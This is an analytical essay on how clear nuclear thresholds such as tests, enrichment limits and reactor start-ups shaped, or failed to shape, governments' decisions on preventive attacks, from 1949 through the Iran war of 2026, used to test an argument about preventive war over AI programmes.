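The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a global network for detecting nuclear explosions. According to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*, the network will have 321 stations when complete, and about 90 per cent of its stations and laboratories already work. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Inter Press Service reported that 94 of its seismic stations picked up the 2013 test, and that the CTBTO alerted its members more than an hour before North Korea announced it.

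Seismic stations monitor for underground tests and have to distinguish an explosion from mine blasts and the hundreds of earthquakes that occur every day. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains how they do it. An explosion pushes rock outwards and produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake usually comes from rock slipping sideways and produces relatively more shear and surface waves. Mines tend to fire their charges in a rapid sequence, which produces a different signal from a single large blast.

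Three other kinds of station supplement the seismometers. Hydroacoustic stations detect sound from underwater explosions, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound from explosions in the atmosphere. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. Radionuclide evidence matters most for proving that an explosion was nuclear, because a small nuclear test and a large chemical explosion can produce similar seismic waves. But an underground test does not always release enough radioactive material to detect. Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017) says that monitors usually, but not always, found fallout after North Korea's tests, depending on whether the underground cavity leaked or collapsed.

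A state can try to muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. In a 1966 American experiment, a 380-ton nuclear explosion in a salt cavity produced seismic waves like those of a 5.4-ton explosion in solid contact with the rock. The National Research Council doubts that anyone could reliably hide a test much above a kiloton this way, and thinks that Russia and China have the best chance of hiding a smaller one. A country testing for the first time would have much less experience to draw on, so the tests that matter most to a government worried about a new nuclear state are also the most likely to be noticed.

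A current dispute shows that an alleged test near the limit of detection can be hard to confirm. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device at Lop Nor, its old test site, on 22 June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, described a magnitude 2.75 explosion that China had muffled by decoupling. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded". The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd (2026), said that the network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, both far below the 500 tonnes of TNT at which it can identify explosions consistent with a nuclear test. The data alone could not establish their cause.

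The National Research Council's formula for small explosions in areas such as Lop Nor shows how much room this leaves. It relates seismic magnitude m to yield Y, in kilotons, as

m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 20 tons if nobody muffled the explosion. If a cavity in hard rock reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the range the council considers plausible, the true yield would be 400 to 800 tons. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists three possibilities: a test too small for the network to detect, a test that its analysts missed, or no test at all.

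Even a government that is confident it has detected a test may not be able to show others why. The CTBTO gives its data to all member states but leaves them to decide whether an explosion was nuclear. On-site inspections could help settle a dispute, but they will be available only if the test-ban treaty enters into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The United States has better instruments of its own, but much of their data is secret, which limits its use in persuading allies.

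### Bombs without tests and missiles without bombs

A test proves that a state can make a nuclear device explode and that it had enough material for at least one. The state may still have no second device, and the one it tested may be too large to fit on a missile.

A state can also have a bomb without testing it. The United States had not tested the design of the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. An untested weapon might fail, especially if it has to survive a missile flight, but a rival could not safely assume that it would. The absence of a test is therefore less reassuring than in Bas and Coe's model, where success is always visible. This is particularly true once a state has enough material for a bomb.

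Outsiders can often see missile launches, but a state may build missiles long before it has a nuclear warhead, or for unrelated reasons, because the same missiles can carry conventional explosives. Deployed missiles indicate a usable nuclear force only if there is other evidence that the state has warheads for them.

The argument about AI uses enrichment levels, weapon tests and deployed missiles for its nuclear comparison. Of these, only enrichment levels reliably come before the first bomb, and outsiders know them largely through inspections the state has agreed to. A test could still prompt an attack meant to prevent an arsenal, because a new nuclear state may have few weapons and no dependable way to deliver them. But the attacker would have to accept the risk of missing a weapon, and that risk grows with every bomb the state builds and hides.

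## How clear were nuclear thresholds when governments had to act?

Eight countries are known to have tested nuclear weapons. A first test is the most visible threshold in a nuclear programme, but no government has attacked any of these countries in response to one. The peacetime attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria, and later on Iran's facilities, were against countries that had not tested a weapon.

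### The Soviet test of 1949

The United States had drawn no red line against a Soviet bomb and did not expect the Soviets to have one soon. CIA analysts considered mid-1953 the most probable date and, according to Burr (2009), repeated that estimate three days before President Truman announced the Soviet test.

The United States noticed the explosion of 29 August because it had spent two years building a system to look for one. The system had been running routinely only since the spring, so the Americans might have missed a Soviet test a year earlier. It had produced 111 alerts, all from natural events such as earthquakes, before a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on 3 September. Six days later, the CIA's director told Truman of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific but could not say for certain what had caused it.

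The Soviet leadership had wanted to keep the test secret because news of it would give the United States a reason to speed up its own programme. Truman made the test public on 23 September and played it down. He told Americans in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949) that other nations had always been expected to develop atomic energy eventually.

Some people in Washington wanted a preventive war, but the timing of their interest was not closely tied to the Soviet test. Gentile, a military historian, describes the idea as widespread in postwar planning, though leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first offended an American ideal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were already working out how to use the atomic bomb in October 1945. Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews made the best-known public call for preventive war in August 1950, almost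 a year after Truman announced the test, and the administration disowned it.

The fullest official response to the Soviet bomb was a secret report to the National Security Council, NSC 68 (1950), which listed war as one of four possible courses but recommended changing the Soviet system "by means short of war". NSC 68 judged that American atomic weapons could deliver a powerful blow and open the way to victory in a long war, but that this was not enough to improve the country's position in the Cold War. It called for a large military build-up and warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack, so the threshold that now mattered was a large Soviet arsenal.

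### China in 1964

The United States expected China's nuclear test. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought it was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy mused about sending an unmarked aircraft to destroy the Chinese facilities, and his officials raised the possibility of joint action with the Soviet Union. They also discussed military action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001).

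McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed all this as talk. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified papers to show that it went further, and that officials began contingency planning for air attacks. The most careful study came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, who finished it in April 1964. He considered four methods:

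- American bombing would take a great many sorties, and Beijing or Moscow might mistake it for the start of a general war.
- Taiwan lacked the means to bomb the sites itself, and the United States could not convincingly hide any help it gave.
- The United States had no agents in China who could carry out a ground attack.
- A hundred-man Taiwanese sabotage team, dropped from the air, could do great damage but could not completely destroy a plant.

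Even a successful attack would delay China's bomb by perhaps four or five years. Robert Johnson thought other governments might accept an attack if China was openly violating a worldwide arms control treaty or had attacked a neighbour. But China would probably test a bomb before anyone could negotiate the treaty. In his analysis, progress toward a bomb did not justify an attack, however visible that progress was.

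American intelligence about that progress was partly wrong. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' first tests had, but the enrichment plant at Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium by mid-January 1964. In August, satellite photographs showed a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur, and analysts correctly concluded that this was a test site that could be ready in two months. They still forecast no test before 1965, because they thought China would not have enough plutonium. On 15 October, CIA scientists wrote that a test could come at any time and would come within six to eight months. China tested the next day, and the debris showed that the bomb contained uranium. A government that shared the analysts' assumption and was waiting for China to obtain enough fissile material would have been tracking plutonium production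 instead of enrichment at Lanzhou.

A month earlier, on 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers had recommended letting the Chinese test happen rather than taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed the same day. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons did not matter against either the Soviet Union or the United States. Burr and Richelson attribute the restraint to the Soviet refusal, Johnson's determination to avoid war with China as the fighting in Vietnam grew, and State Department studies that expected a nuclear China to be cautious. The coming election probably mattered too. The White House had been keener to attack in 1963, when the test was only predicted, than in September 1964, when it had photographs of the test tower.

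On 29 September the State Department's spokesman tried to reassure people by telling reporters that China might soon explode a device but was far from being able to deliver one. Officials hoped to upstage Beijing and show its neighbours that the United States was watching. The world reacted fairly calmly, except in Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek demanded strikes before China could deliver its weapons.

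William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state and McGeorge's brother, had earlier suggested a speech hinting at preventive action. Robert Johnson objected that the warning could help China foil an attack and would give it an excuse for building the bomb. A government that announces a red line therefore gives up the surprise that a preventive attacker usually needs.

Interest in striking China continued after the test. In the spring of 1965, American naval officials proposed sinking China's first missile-launching submarine on its maiden voyage. As in 1950, some officials had turned to the next threshold and expected it much too soon. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the 1980s.

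### India and North Korea test despite warnings

India's test in 1974 broke limits that other governments had stated beforehand. India had made the plutonium in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Both countries had supplied these on condition that India use them for peaceful purposes, and both had warned that they would not accept a nuclear explosion as a peaceful use. On 18 May, India set off a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

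The label had some basis, since American and Soviet engineers had experimented with nuclear explosions for excavation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) treats any nuclear explosive device like a weapon, but India had never signed it. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, the United States reacted mildly, and the main exporting countries began meeting to tighten their rules. Nobody doubted that an explosion had taken place, but governments disagreed about what it meant. India then took many years to turn the device into a dependable weapon.

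North Korea announced on 3 October 2006 that it would conduct a nuclear test. The next day the American envoy Christopher Hill said that the United States would not live with a nuclear North Korea. North Korea tested on 9 October, with a yield below a kiloton, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. An attack would have been extremely dangerous by then, because North Korea probably had material for several bombs and its artillery could hit Seoul. President George W. Bush set a new limit, warning North Korea not to transfer nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. American officials later said that North Korea had already been helping Syria build a reactor.

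### Lines that governments left unenforced

A government may also have reasons not to notice that another country has crossed a nuclear threshold. Israel had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. In November 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, explained that an untested, unannounced weapon would not count as introduced. American officials took "introduce" to mean physical possession, and they increasingly believed that Israel had a bomb or was close to having one.

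In September 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that neither government published and that historians have reconstructed from other documents. Israel would not test or declare a weapon, and the United States would end its visits to the Dimona reactor and stop pressing Israel to sign the NPT. The two leaders in effect moved the threshold from having a bomb to revealing one, so Israel could keep an arsenal without forcing the United States to respond.

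Ten years later, American experts could not agree on whether a nuclear test had taken place. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces two flashes because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. A panel of scientists appointed by the White House judged that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, and suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite. Many people in the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories disagreed, and suspicion fell mainly on Israel, perhaps with South African help. A finding against Israel would have upset the 1969 understanding, and under a 1977 law it could have required the United States to cut off aid. The administration therefore had good reason to prefer an uncertain finding, though this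 does not prove that politics shaped the panel's conclusion.

The line set for Pakistan was more precise. In September 1984 President Reagan wrote privately to its military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, setting a limit of 5 per cent on uranium enrichment. Reaching 5 per cent takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium, so the limit left little margin. American officials soon had evidence that Pakistan had exceeded it, but Reagan continued aid because the United States was arming the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. A 1985 law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, did so until 1990, when Bush refused and most aid stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before, and the timing of the cut-off fits the end of the Afghan campaign better than it fits any one step in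 Pakistan's programme.

Two governments can treat the same nuclear step very differently, as they did with North Korea's plutonium. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. Reprocessing them would give it enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs. The American defence secretary, William Perry, had planners prepare a strike on the site, and he later wrote that the United States had been ready to risk war to stop the reprocessing. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and by October the United States and North Korea had agreed to freeze the programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

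The agreement collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced during 2003 that it had reprocessed the rods. The United States did not attack. The physical step was the same as in 1994, but the American government had other priorities, having invaded Iraq in March 2003, and less evidence, because no inspectors remained to report how far the work had gone.

### Reactor start-up as a deadline

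Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. Menachem Begin's government had approved an attack in principle the previous October, and Israel is widely believed to have tried sabotage and assassination before that. Begin said the reactor would start within a few months and that bombing it afterwards would spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

The reactor's start-up mattered to Israel mainly because it would limit Israel's own options. After start-up, Iraq would still have had to build a bomb without alerting the French technicians and international inspectors at the site. But the consequences of an Israeli attack would have become much worse in a single day. A threshold of this kind gives the attacker a reason to act before the rival reaches it, and the attacker needs only a rough idea of when that will happen.

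The deadline did not settle whether the attack on Osirak was justified. The Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack. Later research in Iraqi sources suggests that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret programme.

In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside a building in the Syrian desert. They showed a nearly finished reactor much like the one at Yongbyon. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building held a reactor but had little confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme, since nobody had found a plant to separate the plutonium. Bush declined, and Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September.

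Israel did not officially admit to the raid until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Olmert had to convince his own cabinet and keep Washington informed, but he made no case to the public and evidently didn't need to, because the attack was small enough to keep quiet.

### Kennedy's line in Cuba

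The Cuban missile crisis is the best case for the power of a declared line, although Kennedy declared his too late to influence Khrushchev's original decision to send missiles. On 4 September 1962 Kennedy said publicly that the United States had no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba, and that "the gravest issues would arise" if it found any. Khrushchev had decided to send such missiles months earlier. The first were already at sea, and he did not call the ships back.

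An American spy plane photographed the missile sites in Cuba on 14 October. Two days later, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would increase the danger. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, doubted that the missiles changed the military balance and called them mainly a domestic political problem. Kennedy rejected an immediate air strike and ordered a naval blockade. Khrushchev removed the missiles in exchange for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

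The line made inaction much harder for Kennedy. His adviser Theodore Sorensen later said that Kennedy drew it where he believed the Soviets were not and would not go. He had not based it on which weapons would be intolerable, and he might have chosen a different line if he had known about the missiles in September. The crisis came closer to war than any of the nuclear tests did, and it arose because the Soviet Union was moving existing missiles to Cuba.

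### What predicted attacks

A few famous cases cannot show what usually leads governments to attack. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the instances they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck, or seriously considered striking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They found that three conditions made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target, and divergent foreign policy interests. They did not find that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers.

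The statistical estimate for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2020, Fox and colleagues got the same figures from the original data and code, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test the historical judgements behind the data, such as when a White House discussion counts as "serious".

The dataset also mixes very different situations. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which nuclear facilities or materials in non-nuclear states became targets. Some came during existing wars, as when the Allies attacked Germany's heavy-water supply in Norway or the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. A government already at war needs no nuclear threshold to justify another target. Counting attacks that governments seriously considered alongside those they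 carried out can also hide the effect of risks that stop a government at the last moment. In 1964, for example, fear of a wider war helped stop an attack on China that officials had studied for more than a year.

The three conditions describe relationships and governments, which usually change slowly, rather than thresholds. They therefore explain which programmes are at risk better than they explain when an attack will come. Israel and Iraq had been enemies since 1948, for example, so their enmity cannot explain why the raid came in June 1981. The reactor's expected start date explains the timing much better. The study also provides little evidence on whether tests provoke attacks, because it covers countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

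### Did the lines cause the decisions?

In most of these cases the threshold did not decide whether a government would use force. Begin's cabinet approved the Osirak raid eight months before it happened, and the reactor's start-up affected the date and the public explanation. Reagan cared more about Afghanistan, and Nixon more about relations with Israel, than about the nuclear limits they discussed. President Johnson had already rejected an attack on China when it held its first nuclear test. Cuba is the main exception, because Kennedy's own statements narrowed his choices.

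A public commitment, though, seems to push a leader toward action mainly when he has a response whose risks he can accept. Bush said in 2003 that the United States would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, but he tolerated them after 2006. Kennedy could blockade Cuba, which was close to the American coast and where his navy was far stronger, while an attack on North Korea would have risked the destruction of Seoul.

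This weakens the nuclear half of Mazarr's argument. He is probably right that a government would struggle to identify when to attack a rival's AI programme, but governments that could identify when to attack a nuclear programme usually didn't. They held back because of the damage a war would do, uncertainty about targets, or a need for the other country's help. If the same things restrain the United States and China, the lack of a clear AGI threshold adds less to the case against preventive war than the nuclear comparison suggests.

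The best reply in defense of focal points is that governments used them mainly for intelligence and diplomacy, not for starting wars. Nuclear thresholds gave intelligence agencies something definite to look for. The United States built a detection network before the Soviet Union had tested anything, and sent spy planes and satellites over Lop Nur before China's test. The thresholds also gave diplomats something to bargain over. Nixon and Meir could reach an understanding about testing because each would know if Israel openly broke it, and the 1994 agreement with North Korea was possible because inspectors could count and seal the fuel rods. The NPT also defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

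A list of crises also leaves out many of the lines that worked, because nobody has reason to consider attacking a country that stops early. In 1976, under heavy pressure from the United States, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a reprocessing plant from France. Taiwan gave up its work on reprocessing after similar pressure, and shut down its largest research reactor in 1988. In both cases American officials could object to a particular building years before anyone had a bomb. They also had far more influence over these two allies, which depended on American protection, than over China or North Korea.

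## What did the lines drawn around Iran's programme achieve?

Iran is the best-documented recent test of nuclear red lines. For years the IAEA reported every few months how much enriched uranium Iran had, so anyone could compare the agency's figures with the limits that Israel and the United States had announced. Both countries eventually attacked Iran.

The UN Security Council set the first limit in 2006, when it ordered Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment. Iran refused, and by 2012 it was running thousands of centrifuges, some of them enriching to 20 per cent.

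### Two lines in 2012

On 27 September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. Washington Examiner's *Full Text of Netanyahu's U.N. Address* (2012) shows that he divided enrichment into low, medium and high stages and put the line at the end of the medium stage, before Iran had enough 20 per cent uranium to make one bomb after further enrichment. He expected Iran to reach the line by the following spring or summer.

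Netanyahu drew his line at uranium enrichment because he considered the enrichment plants "the only nuclear installations that we can definitely see and credibly target". Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom, which Israel might never find.

He did not say how many kilograms he meant. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported unconfirmed claims that the limit was 240 kilograms, but thought that about 200 might be enough for a bomb. BICOM, a British research organisation, put the amount at about 225. The Bipartisan Policy Center gave a lower figure, 155 kilograms, but it seems to have counted only the uranium, while the others counted the uranium hexafluoride gas that goes through the centrifuges. The gas is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so 155 kilograms of uranium is about 229 kilograms of gas. Measured as gas, the estimates therefore ranged from roughly 200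 to 250 kilograms.

The United States drew its line much closer to a finished weapon. In a January 2012 interview, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said that Iran was seeking a nuclear capability but was not trying to develop a weapon, and that developing one was the red line (CBS News, *Panetta*). The Iran Times read this as a retreat from the demand that Iran stop enriching. Two months later, Obama said that his policy was to prevent Iran from "obtaining" a weapon, and that he would not settle for containing a nuclear Iran (White House, *President Obama at 2012 AIPAC Policy Conference*, 2012).

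Obama refused to adopt anything like Netanyahu's line. According to PBS, he and his advisers thought it would commit the United States to military action at a time of Iran's choosing. One official added that drawing a line shows the other side that it can go right up to it "without any risk at all". The United States may have had a more precise line in private, since the Israelis knew which signs of weapon-building the Americans would look for, according to a column in The Washington Post.

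### How Iran behaved near Israel's line

Iran kept producing uranium enriched to 20 per cent after the speech. It also kept converting some of it from gas into uranium oxide, to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Oxide cannot go straight back into a centrifuge, so each conversion moved Iran away from Netanyahu's line. The table gives the IAEA's figures in kilograms of gas. Those for November 2013 are converted from the Bipartisan Policy Center's uranium weights.

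| Date | Total produced at 20% | Still held as gas |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | about 90 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 182 |
| August 2013 | 372.5 | 185.8 |
| November 2013 | about 410 | about 197 |

BICOM reported that Iran was making about 15 kilograms a month when Netanyahu spoke. If it had stopped converting the gas, it would have had 240 kilograms by about June 2013, which matches his forecast. But the Arms Control Association's *Cliff Notes on the May 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* put the stock at 182 kilograms. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013) reported that Iran produced 48.5 kilograms over the next three months, but its stock grew by only 3.8. Ynetnews quoted Mark Hibbs, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying that Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack.

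The figures also give reason to doubt the speech's effect. Iran had already converted about half of its 20 per cent gas before Netanyahu spoke, and it converted about half of what it produced over the following year. The speech cannot have started the practice, though the press had already reported an Israeli limit. The stock almost stopped growing in mid-2013, as it neared 200 kilograms, which is better evidence of restraint.

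Meanwhile, Iran added centrifuges, which the line did not cover. In the three months to August 2013 it installed 1,861 more first-generation centrifuges at its Natanz plant, where it had also installed about a thousand of a newer model. Iran was staying behind the line while reducing the time it would need to cross it. Netanyahu made much the same complaint in a later speech, according to a United Nations summary.

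In November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with the United States and five other powers, under which it would give up its uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent. World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* reported that Iran held 209.1 kilograms in January 2014, which was over the lowest estimate of Israel's limit, and had diluted or converted all of it by July. Netanyahu called the deal a "historic mistake" when it was reached. *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*, by the political scientist Allison (2013), replied that Netanyahu should have welcomed the deal by his own measure. Netanyahu's objection suggests that he cared about Iran's whole ability to enrich, and had set his limit on the 20 per cent stock because it was easy to point to.

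### The limits of 2015

The full agreement of July 2015 set limits that inspectors could check. For fifteen years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level, about a quarter of the roughly 1,100 kilograms needed to make one bomb. For the first ten years, it would also run only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges.

American negotiators chose these numbers to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice an attempt to build a bomb and respond. The one-year target was a political choice, but once Iran and the other governments had accepted the resulting limits, measurements could show whether Iran had breached them.

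The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran waited a year, then exceeded the 300-kilogram and 3.67 per cent limits within about a week in July 2019. It described these breaches as reversible responses to the American withdrawal, and no government used force over them.

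### From 20 per cent to 60 without an attack

In January 2021 Iran went back to enriching uranium to 20 per cent. That April it began enriching to 60 per cent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. European governments objected that Iran had no credible civilian need for such material, but they and the United States kept negotiating with Iran.

By early 2022 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 182 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, more than the 155 kilograms that the Bipartisan Policy Center had taken to be Israel's line. By May it also had about 43 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow, a plant built inside a mountain, found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, which Iran called an unintended fluctuation. Israel had carried out sabotage and assassinations in Iran for years,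 but it did not bomb the enrichment plants.

### The attacks of June 2025

Iran had about 182 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in October 2024 and 408.6 kilograms by mid-May 2025, enough for about nine bombs if it enriched the material further. Trump, back in office, was negotiating a new agreement, and his administration changed its position on enrichment during the talks. In April his envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran might keep enriching to 3.67 per cent. He reversed himself the next day, and in May he said that the United States could not allow even 1 per cent of an enrichment capability.

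On 12 June the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The finding mainly concerned Iran's failure to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites, much of it from work that had ended by the early 2000s. The Board did not find that Iran had begun to build a bomb. Iran responded by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit the next day.

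Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Netanyahu said that Iran had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn its uranium into weapons, and could have one within a year, perhaps within months. But in March Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

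Trump said that he didn't care what Gabbard had told Congress, and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The United States had attacked even though its own intelligence agencies had not publicly reported that Iran had crossed the line Panetta and Obama had drawn. Trump had also set a different kind of threshold, a sixty-day deadline for Iran to make a deal, and when Israel attacked he pointed out that it was day 61.

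### War and lost uranium in 2026

The strikes badly damaged the plants, but outsiders lost most of their knowledge of the programme as a result. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the inspectors. The IAEA (2025) recorded Grossi's attempts to restart inspections, including a request for a special report on the enriched uranium. Iran did not let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

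The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, which India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran* gives as the start of the present war. JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile* reports that the opening strike killed Khamenei. IAEA inspectors had not returned to the bombed plants, so no new measurement there can have prompted the attack. Trump had also claimed that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites.

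In June 2026 the United States and Iran tried to deal with the uranium by agreement. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that the deal called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived American-backed sanctions. But the wording quoted in Today.Az's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026) committed Iran only to discussing a mechanism for dealing with the uranium, with on-site dilution under IAEA supervision as the minimum. The two sides had sixty days to finish a permanent agreement. The truce was collapsing by early July, according to Turse's *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later said that fighting had resumed after fifteen days.

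Nobody outside Iran can now say how much enriched uranium it has. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, but it cannot establish the stock's present size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In March its chief, Grossi, believed that a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan. Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reports that he said in September that inspectors had had virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council that month, according to Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (2026).

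Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) describes a confidential report from November in which the agency said it still did not know the exact location of the plant Iran had declared the day before the 2025 war, or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran told the agency that month that talks on inspections could not advance while the country was under threat of attack, according to Enikos' *Ιράν*, a Greek news report. The attacks and the threat of more had therefore made another threshold crossing harder to detect.

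Leaders kept announcing red lines that they were less and less able to check. Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'* reported in November that the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stock and never resume enrichment. Trump repeated that Iran would never have a nuclear weapon. Asked about a rumour that Iran was making a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives and requires no enrichment, he said that he would not allow that either. Araghchi's own red line was that the enriched uranium must not leave the country, and he said that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed "for now".

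By early December the fighting had become mainly a contest over shipping. CBS News' *Live Updates* describes an American blockade of Iranian ports and repeated attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran said would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. The White House insisted that the strait was open. In 2012 Panetta had called blocking the strait a second American red line, and Netanyahu told the UN that year that this red line had made Iran back off. The threat had much less force in 2026, when the United States was already at war with Iran.

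### Restraint, retreat or opportunity

The case that the lines restrained Iran is good for 2013 and stronger for the years after 2015. Iran held its stock of 20 per cent enriched uranium gas below most estimates of Israel's limit, gave it up under the interim deal, and then kept to much tighter limits for more than three years. Threats probably contributed, but so did sanctions, and Iran made its largest concessions when it received something in return. The restraint lasted only about a year after the United States withdrew from the 2015 deal. That deal's limits were clear and closely monitored, which MIRI says MAIM's red lines are not. They failed anyway because Iran could no longer expect to benefit from observing them.

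A second view is that governments moved the lines whenever Iran crossed them. The Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, the 2015 agreement allowed enrichment to 3.67 per cent, and governments later tolerated 60 per cent. Israel tolerated a breach of its 2012 line for about three years. This account fits the period from 2019 to 2024 well but the United States less well, which kept its line at a nuclear weapon until Trump's envoy replaced it with a stricter one. It also does not explain why the tolerance ended in 2025.

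Opportunity explains the timing of Israel's attack much better. In the autumn of 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed partly to deter an Israeli attack, and in October it destroyed important Iranian air defences. Netanyahu later said that he ordered preparations for an attack on the nuclear programme in November 2024 and first planned it for the following April. The order therefore came before most of the growth in Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and seven months before the IAEA board's vote.

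The pattern continued in 2026. On 4 December Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government, a condition unrelated to uranium. CBS News also cites an AP report that Netanyahu had been close to ordering strikes but held off because he could not get American support. Netanyahu's office denied the report.

Israel probably wanted to attack because Iran's programme was growing, and chose that moment because Iran was weak. Iran's stock of enriched uranium could supply nine bombs, which made waiting more dangerous, and Israel may also have had intelligence about weapons work that it could not publish.

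If so, the episode undercuts the premise that a government needs an agreed milestone before it will start a preventive war. Israel and the United States had some of the most precisely measured thresholds in nuclear history. They did not attack when Iran crossed several of them, and then attacked over a claim about weapons work that American intelligence had not endorsed. A government that wanted to attack a rival's AI programme could make a similar claim about an approaching breakthrough, or set a sixty-day deadline of its own. But unlike Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

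## Have states fought preventive wars without a threshold?

Governments feared the growing strength of their rivals long before they could monitor enrichment levels or test explosions. An article in Military Strategy Magazine traces the impulse to attack a rising rival back to the Peloponnesian War and lists three recurring ingredients, none of which is a threshold: shifting power, fear of the future, and forceful warnings that the state will suffer a terrible fate unless it acts.

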